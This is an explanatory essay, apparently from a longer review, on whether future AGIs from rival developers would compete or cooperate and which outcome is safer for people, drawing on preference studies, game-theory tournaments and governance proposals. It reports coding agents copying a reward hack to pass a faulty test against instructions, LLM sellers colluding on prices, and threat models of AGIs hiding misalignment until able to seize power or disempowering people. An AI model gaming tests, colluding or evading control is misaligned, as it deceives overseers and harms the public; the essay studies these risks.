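*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports the opposite trend, with models increasingly agreeing about which sentences in a web page are worth highlighting. Two models from 2024 had an agreement score of 0.056 and two from 2026 scored 0.178, compared with about 0.04 for two human readers. Both results can be true, since models could increasingly agree about what matters in a text while writing about it in different ways. A judgement about what matters is closer to a goal than a choice of words is, but it doesn't reveal what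 a model would try to bring about.

### Shared preferences

Mazeika, Yin, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) looked for goals more directly in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs. They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. More capable models made more consistent choices, and their utility functions were more alike, even across companies. The researchers suspect that overlapping training data causes the similarity.

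Some of these preferences are relevant to rivalry. With a few exceptions, more capable models were more opposed to gaining power by force. Models moderately favoured both other kinds of power and the spread of AIs like themselves. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Later work casts doubt on how firmly models hold such preferences. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of preferences stayed much the same across these tasks, but the rate at which a model traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. Two copies of the same model could therefore disagree if they were working on different tasks.

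Stated preferences may also have little effect on behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted a ranking to the choices of each of seven models, and the rankings correctly predicted 94% of further choices. But when they tried to use these preferences to improve the models' performance, they found no reliable effect. If an AGI would not work harder for an outcome it prefers, it is unlikely to compete with other AGIs for it.

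Studies of moral choices show a similar gap. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 3,000 real-world dilemmas. Every pair of models made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 or more. People's choices as a group also correlated with the models' at 0.99, so part of the agreement probably reflects dilemmas with widely accepted answers. The models' choices matched the values they claimed to hold much less closely, with an average correlation of 0.32.

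In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from ten developers. To avoid relying on stated preferences, the researchers made each model start the tasks it chose. All the models preferred explaining a concept to giving an ethical judgement, and their rankings of question types had a median correlation of 0.79. For professional tasks, such as work in real estate or technical services, the correlation was only about 0.5 to 0.6, and for some pairs of models it was close to zero.

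The models differed most when they could choose what to do. When Wang and colleagues asked for essays on any subject, 84% were contemplative, with memory and attention among the favourite themes. When the models had free time with a computer and internet access, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. AIs may therefore seem more alike in conversation than they are in action. But an AI that prefers astronomy and one that prefers mathematical patterns would have little reason to compete.

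Differences in attitude to risk could matter more. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found that models from different companies chose substantially different investments from the same options. All the models were risk-averse, but to different degrees. Attacking a rival is a gamble, so two AGIs that wanted the same resources might differ in whether they would fight for them.

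### Opponents that cooperate

AIs with opposed goals do not always compete. In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published an experiment in which simple programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program learned by trial and error to increase its own profit. Although the programs could not send messages, they learned to keep prices well above the competitive level. If one program cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually raised prices again.

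Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found similar behaviour in language models in 2024. They told agents running on GPT-4 to seek long-term profit, without telling them to collude. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and apparently harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. In 2025 Kushal Agrawal and colleagues studied sellers run by language models in simulated auctions. The sellers colluded more when they could message one another, and some models colluded more than others.

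Each agent in these markets would have gained by taking the other's customers, but both held back, and customers paid higher prices. Such cooperation requires much less than the verified agreements that some writers expect between superintelligences, but it depends on the ability to retaliate. A seller that cuts its price today can expect retaliation to lower its profits later. An AGI that permanently disabled its only rival would face no such retaliation, so the pricing experiments are weak evidence about whether it would hold back.

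A simpler test of how AIs treat opponents is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses each round whether to cooperate with the other or betray them. In 2025, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of this game between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and well-known strategies such as copying the opponent's last move. They varied the chance that each round would be the last.

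In tournaments, Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that betrayed them. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when opponents took advantage of them, so they did badly in hostile tournaments. Anthropic's model was the most forgiving. The companies use much of the same public text, so their own training choices probably account for part of the difference. But the researchers told every model to score points, so the tournaments compared how the models pursue an assigned goal and could not show what goals they already had. Developers have also replaced these models several times since.

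### Agents that copy one another

AI agents can also become more alike by watching one another work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions told agents to report a task they could not complete and forbade them from writing code just to get past the test. An agent cheated if it used such code to pass the faulty test.

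Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that could read a record of their teammates' work, in which an automatic check had labelled each piece accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Among those that saw only honest work, 4% did. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record and tested three OpenAI models:

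| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Rejecting cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The record gave them a working method as well as a sign of what the system would allow.

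Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, placed one persistent cheat in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Cheating spread from 11% of agents in the first round to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Copying did not seem to give agents a lasting new goal. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. The models' parameters never changed, so the habit mostly faded when the conversation ended. Vaid leaves open whether the habit would last if developers trained later models on the accepted work.

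The experiments were less varied than the number of agents suggests. Vaid counted each model session separately, and once per round, and 16,129 of the 20,111 used the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, so the results are mainly about how copies of one model influence one another. The experiments covered only programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

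Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This is better evidence of a difference between makers than a difference in writing style would be, because it concerns whether a model follows a rule when its teammates don't. But the pattern may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

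An honest agent also has to speak up early. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. These agents were teammates with the same task. An AGI whose goals opposed the cheating agent's would have a stronger reason to resist the cheat, though it might also have a reason to learn it.

### From today's models to AGIs

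Several of these patterns become stronger as models improve, which is the best reason to expect them in AGIs. More capable models have more consistent preferences, and they are more like each other in the mistakes they make and the preferences they state. If the trend continued, AGIs from different companies might agree about most things. They might also share flaws, including any that made them misaligned.

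The trend could also stop. Developers now rely heavily on the same human writing to train their models, but an AGI might learn mainly from its own work. An AGI that had spent years running a bank could have quite different priorities from one that had spent years running a laboratory, even if both began as the same model. AGIs that could rewrite their own goals might become more alike or less alike, and experiments on models with fixed parameters can't settle which.

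Overall similarity can also hide the difference that matters most. Suppose AGIs A and B rank 500 possible outcomes in the same order, except for the top two. A's first choice is that A controls the world's computers and its second is that B does, while B reverses these two. The correlation between their rankings would be 0.9999999. Researchers would probably conclude that the two had identical goals, but each AGI would have a reason to disable the other.

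None of these experiments gave a model a realistic chance to get rid of its competitors permanently. A model that refuses to take power by force in a multiple-choice question might or might not refuse if it could succeed. The tests are more useful for ruling out the assumption that AIs from different companies must have different blind spots.

As long as people control AGIs, opposed goals will most likely come from those people. Companies that compete for customers and states that prepare for war with each other will give their AGIs conflicting tasks, however similar the underlying models are. If AGIs escape human control, rivalry will depend more on whether each AGI pursues its own interests. Hao and Ho's experiments with short dialogues suggest that training can change what a model treats as itself, so developers may have some influence over this.

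A developer could try to train AGIs to care about results, regardless of which AGI achieves them. For example, two AGIs that wanted patients to recover, no matter which of them provided the treatment, would have little to compete over. They would also have no selfish reason to expose each other's mistakes.

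## Which outcome is safer for people

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider a case in which every new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AGI defeats all its rivals, the survivor has a 10% chance of being aligned. If a large population of AGIs survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would probably do better with the large population, because some of the AGIs would take their side. But this depends on how many aligned AGIs it takes to protect people.

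### The arithmetic of ten AGIs

Suppose that ten AGIs survive and each has an independent 10% chance of being aligned. The chance that at least one is aligned is then 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If one aligned AGI is enough to protect people, ten AGIs are much safer than one. If people need at least three aligned AGIs, their chance falls to 7%, which is worse than the 10% chance with a single AGI. If one misaligned AGI could destroy everything, all ten would have to be aligned, and the chance of that is one in ten billion.

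The chances may not be independent. If every maker used the same flawed methods, the ten AGIs might all be aligned or all be misaligned, and people would have the same 10% chance as with one. Such a failure could be hard to notice. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when systems with a shared flaw all confidently reach the same wrong answer, their agreement can look like successful checking.

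Better alignment methods would change the comparison:

| Situation | Each AGI has a 10% chance | Each AGI has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One AGI | 10% | 90% |
| Ten AGIs, one aligned AGI is enough | 65% | over 99.99% |
| Ten AGIs, people need three aligned | 7% | over 99.99% |
| Ten AGIs, all aligned or all misaligned | 10% | 90% |
| Ten AGIs, people need all ten aligned | one in ten billion | 35% |

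One aligned AGI out of ten might be enough if defence were easy, or if the other nine were split into two equal camps that both wanted its support. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. People would need more than one aligned AGI if the misaligned ones united against them. They would need all ten to be aligned if any one AGI could release a virus that nobody could stop.

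Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein appeal to the law of large numbers, which makes the aligned share of a large population close to 10% if each AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned. This makes the outcome more predictable, but not always safer. With 100 independent AGIs, people would have a 98% chance of getting enough aligned ones if they needed five, but only a 0.2% chance if they needed 20.

The table also shows safety only as a one-time chance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if AGIs kept fighting one another, people might be better off taking a one-time risk on a single AGI. Suppose that ten AGIs give people a 65% chance of a safe start, but that each year afterwards carries a 2% risk of a war that kills everyone. People's chance of surviving would fall below 10% after about 93 years. A single aligned AGI could end that yearly risk.

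### War with people as bystanders

AGIs that did not want to harm people could still kill them while fighting one another. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a "flash war" between two countries that use AI to watch each other's weapons. Each country sets its system to retaliate with full force if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone.

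In another version, officials make the final decision but have public instructions to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack, so the result is the same. More reliable detectors would make such a war less likely, but the two countries would still be relying on threats of annihilation, with little trust and no way to calm a crisis. The war could happen even if neither system were misaligned, since each could be doing what its government asked.

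*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that AI power is hard to measure. A state can count its rival's aircraft and missiles but can't easily assess what its rival's AI can do, so both sides might expect to win. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already disabled its defences. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to automate part of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and a state that was falling behind might find that idea attractive.

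More capable AI could also prevent some wars. It might make fewer mistakes than frightened officials, and it could help inspectors check that states are keeping arms control agreements. These benefits require governments to trust the AI's reports, which would be hard if each government suspected that the other had deceived or corrupted its AI.

### Safety in a race

Competition between developers could also make each AGI less likely to be aligned. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) considers a leading developer that wants to pause at a dangerous stage so that its safety team can test more safeguards. It can do so if it has a large lead, but if others are close behind, pausing may let a less careful competitor win the race.

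In the example of ten AGIs, suppose racing cuts each one's chance of being aligned from 10% to 5%. If people need only one aligned AGI, their chance of getting it falls from 65% to 40%. If they need at least three, the chance falls from 7% to about 1%.

Competition can also improve safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests that companies might look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to seem more responsible, or build safer products because customers want them. The last works only if customers can tell which products are safe. Customers will leave a company whose AI keeps deleting their files, but they would have no reason to leave one whose AI behaved perfectly while it waited for a chance to seize power. Competition therefore does more to fix visible faults than hidden ones, and hidden misalignment is the greater danger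 to people.

### Losing influence through ordinary competition

People could lose control of the world without a war or a sudden takeover. In Critch's main story, companies start using AI to manage their staff and business deals. Companies that automate less fall behind, so they follow. Automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing then trade more and more with one another, until as a group they need nothing from anyone else. Critch calls this the "production web".

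Life seems to get better at first. Goods become very cheap, and workers who lose their jobs receive generous payments. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and they struggle to prove harm in court because consumers get such good prices. Countries with strict rules relax them or fall behind. By the time people are sure that the companies are acting against their long-term interests, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

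In one version of Critch's story, companies automate managers first, and in another they start with engineers. In a third, banks adapt to the automated companies instead of being left behind. All three end the same way because competition rewards whoever automates next. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. A group of friends walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. Different friends may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and that friend catches up. Similarly, persuading one company to stop automating would do little to change where the economy was heading.

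One critic asked why this would happen if each company's AI were aligned with its shareholders. An aligned AI would still automate the company and invest heavily, but it would use the proceeds for its shareholders, who need food and oxygen. It could also warn them about what was happening and help them negotiate with other companies. The critic thought looking after people would cost so little that companies that did it could easily keep up.

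Critch replied that the trouble would start when boards of directors found their meetings too slow. An automated chief executive might warn its board that meeting less often would lead to decisions the directors liked less. The directors might tell it to go ahead anyway, because their competitors were doing the same. Every board might want all the others to slow down, but fail to reach a binding agreement.

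Both could be right, because paying for people's needs slows growth much less than waiting for their decisions. Suppose an automated company can grow by 50% a year. If it spends 1% of its profits on people, and so grows by 49.5%, a competitor that spends nothing will be only 18% larger after 50 years. But if waiting for human approval halves its growth to 25%, the competitor will be six times as large after ten years. Competition might therefore leave people rich but no longer making the decisions.

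Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this concern from companies to governments and culture. They argue that these systems serve people fairly well today partly because they need people. In the United States, consumers do about 70% of the spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because the customer has earned some too. If AI did the work, most people would lose both their wages and their influence as customers.

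Governments also need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army. This gives rulers a reason to educate their citizens and limits how badly they can treat them, because soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI companies to a state that lives on oil revenue. Such states often depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Norway has avoided this, but it was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still depends on its people's work and taxes, whereas a fully automated state would not.

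Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than they do now while AIs make most of the important decisions. Similarly, many Indigenous peoples in North America have new ways to make and share their art, but little influence over the states they live in. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AIs outbid them for land and energy. Even someone whose income doubled could buy only 40% as much food as before if its price rose fivefold.

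People could try to prevent this by voting for higher taxes on AI companies or for rules that keep people in charge. But the companies could spend money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and a country that restrained its AI might fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues think the problems would therefore make one another worse, and that nobody has a plausible, concrete plan to stop them. Making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough, because the designers would face the same competition.

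This process could start well before AI does whole jobs by itself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. Such a team could win business by working faster, even if its results reflected human values less well.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption, shared by such accounts, that AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stopped while companies still needed nurses and electricians, people would keep much of their bargaining power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a loss of influence is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain it. The loss would not yet be permanent in a country whose citizens could still vote to shut down its data centres and whose officials could carry out the decision.

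Competition drives this process, so one dominant AGI could stop it if it wanted to. It could let people take as long as they liked over a decision, because no competitor would gain from the delay.

### The dangers of a single AGI

If the only AGI is misaligned, nobody is strong enough to correct it. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, its makers would therefore have to align it perfectly at the first attempt. That standard is probably too strict, since an AGI that cared slightly too much about parks could still give people good lives. But a small, permanent mistake about whose interests count, or about whether people may change their minds, could do enormous harm.

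An AGI that nobody can change could make its makers' mistakes permanent. They could reduce this risk by building one that they can correct, but whoever had the authority to correct it would then control the most powerful system in the world.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that courts, companies and rival states can check one another only while none of them can vastly out-think and outperform the rest. Once a state had automated its work, a general who now needs thousands of soldiers to obey an illegal order might need only one AGI. Past dictators grew old and died, but an AGI could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes indefinitely.

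Having only one project could also make wrongdoing harder to detect. Forethought warns that someone could secretly train an AGI to be loyal to a particular person. A single project would have no rivals with the skill and motive to expose this. Government ownership would not guarantee oversight. Only a few leaders in Congress knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Vice President Harry Truman learned about it only after President Roosevelt's death.

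Bostrom gives a possible reason to worry less about concentrated wealth. If AI let people settle other galaxies, one owner might end up with 1,000 of them. The owner could give every living person about ten solar systems by giving away 0.1% of that wealth. At least one major investor in AI is probably that generous. But Bostrom notes that some people care about having more than others, which no amount of wealth can give everyone. People who lived on such a gift would also be unable to stop the owner from taking it back.

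### AGIs that obey rival owners

Each AGI could also reliably obey its owner, rather than being aligned with people in general or pursuing goals of its own. Any rivalry would then be between the owners.

Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) argues that solving alignment could still end in disaster. If AI improves fairly slowly, the first owner of an AGI would find it risky or bloody to stop everyone else from building one. AGIs would then spread and soon become able to improve themselves. Each owner could secretly make an AGI smarter and better armed, and the first to attack would probably win. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round, so nobody could punish a betrayal later.

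One reader hoped instead for a world of about 100 obedient AGIs, owned by governments, companies and a few rich people. If no owner had more than a fifth of the total power, the others could unite against an attacker. The AGIs might also know one another's strength so well that the weaker side in any dispute would give way without a fight.

Another participant doubted that this would last more than a few years. It is easier to blow up a building than to build one that can survive every kind of explosion. Mutually assured destruction also works only if the victim knows whom to punish, and an AGI might hide the source of an attack or make a third party look guilty. Human cooperation may be a misleading model, because people need one another's labour and skills, whereas an owner whose AGI controlled enough robots might not.

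The number of owners would matter a great deal. If each had a 1% chance of starting a catastrophic attack in any year, the chance that at least one of five owners did so would be about 5% in the first year and 39% over ten years. With 100 owners, it would be about 63% in the first year. These figures assume that the owners decide independently and that extra rivals don't deter anyone, so they probably exaggerate the effect of adding owners. But deterrence would have to work on every owner, including any who were reckless or had little to lose.

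Human owners would have some reasons for restraint that a misaligned AGI might lack. A government has cities and citizens that a rival could destroy, which is part of why nuclear deterrence has worked. Obedient AGIs might also help their owners make agreements that neither side could break. One of Critch's critics suggested that once each AGI did what its owner wanted, people could let their AGIs design these agreements. Critch thinks researchers should work on bargaining now, because competition may push owners to give up control before they reach any agreement.

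Whether attackers would have the advantage probably depends on the weapon. An attacker might need to make only one new virus, while defenders would have to detect it, develop a vaccine and get that vaccine to billions of people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes fears that AI could find an enemy's hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. A state with either ability could strike first without expecting nuclear retaliation. Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence designed them.

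In some areas, AI may help defenders more than attackers, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests that progress in those areas could make the world more stable. If an AGI could detect a new disease within days and cheaply filter the air in most buildings, a virus would be a much less useful weapon. But the defenses would have to arrive before the weapons, since a filter that appeared five years after the virus would be too late. A state might also launch its missiles early if it believed, even wrongly, that its submarines were exposed.

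### One project or several

Governments could try to influence how many AGIs there are by changing the number of AGI projects. One common proposal is to combine the leading Western projects into one. Forethought compares the likely effects on racing, security and the concentration of power, and is very uncertain about the overall result. Its best guess is that combining the projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

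A single Western project would end most racing between Western companies, though teams within it might still compete. Its effect on the race with China is less clear. By pooling its computer chips, the United States might gain a larger lead, which it could later use to pause for safety work. But China might combine its own projects in response, and the American project might become slow and bureaucratic. If politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause near the end of the race.

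The effect on security is similarly uncertain. A single project would have fewer separate systems to protect and could get more government help. But it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would try harder to steal from it. If it became very large, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects.

A government could limit the project's power by restricting its political activity, opening it to outside inspection and letting other companies sell services based on its models. Forethought doubts that such limits would be as reliable as competition. A company with rivals has to sell good products to survive, but a single project might ignore these limits once its AGI was so much stronger than anything else that no one could enforce them.

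Bostrom is more concerned with who owns the projects than with how many there are. Under the open global investment model, one or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world. The host government would set safety rules and promise not to seize the companies. Foreign governments might then have less reason to race or sabotage the work, because they would share in the profits and have some say in decisions.

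Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. Stock ownership worldwide has a coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while an American project would have one of about 0.96 even if every American had an equal share. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and people too poor to buy shares would depend on governments or charities to buy shares for them.

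A few people could control the company even if many people owned it. In one of Bostrom's examples, ordinary shares carry one vote each and the most powerful shares carry 1,000. If founders owned 1% of the company through 1,000-vote shares and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration and would prefer voting power to be widely spread too.

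Shareholders would also need a way to enforce their rights against the company and its host government. Bostrom suggests placing data centres in several countries, or building them to shut down unless enough countries regularly send an approval code. For example, if 15 countries held codes and at least ten codes were required, any six countries could stop the work by withholding theirs. These measures might fail against an AGI that could forge the codes or build its own data centres. Bostrom intends the model mainly for the period before superintelligence, when they are more likely to work.

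The model could include one company or many, and Bostrom does not say which would be better. If AGI resembles earlier technologies, competition should lower prices and speed up progress. But if AGI could cause a catastrophe, a single company could pause more easily than several competitors. Competition would also make it harder to keep a harmful product off the market, because if one company refused to sell it, another would probably sell it.

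The example of ten AGIs allows a rough comparison of the two outcomes. Suppose one unhurried project could raise its AGI's chance of being aligned from 10% to 40%. If one aligned AGI were enough, people would do at least as well with ten hurried projects, even if each had only a 5% chance. If people needed three of the ten AGIs to be aligned, the single project would be far safer.

That comparison assumes the single project would be the only one in the world. Bostrom notes that when the international organisation Intelsat built a satellite network, the Soviet Union and its allies created a competitor, Intersputnik. China would likewise have reasons to continue its own AGI work, even if it owned shares in an American company. If one American and one Chinese AGI each had an independent 10% chance of being aligned, there would be a 19% chance that at least one was aligned and a 1% chance that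 both were.
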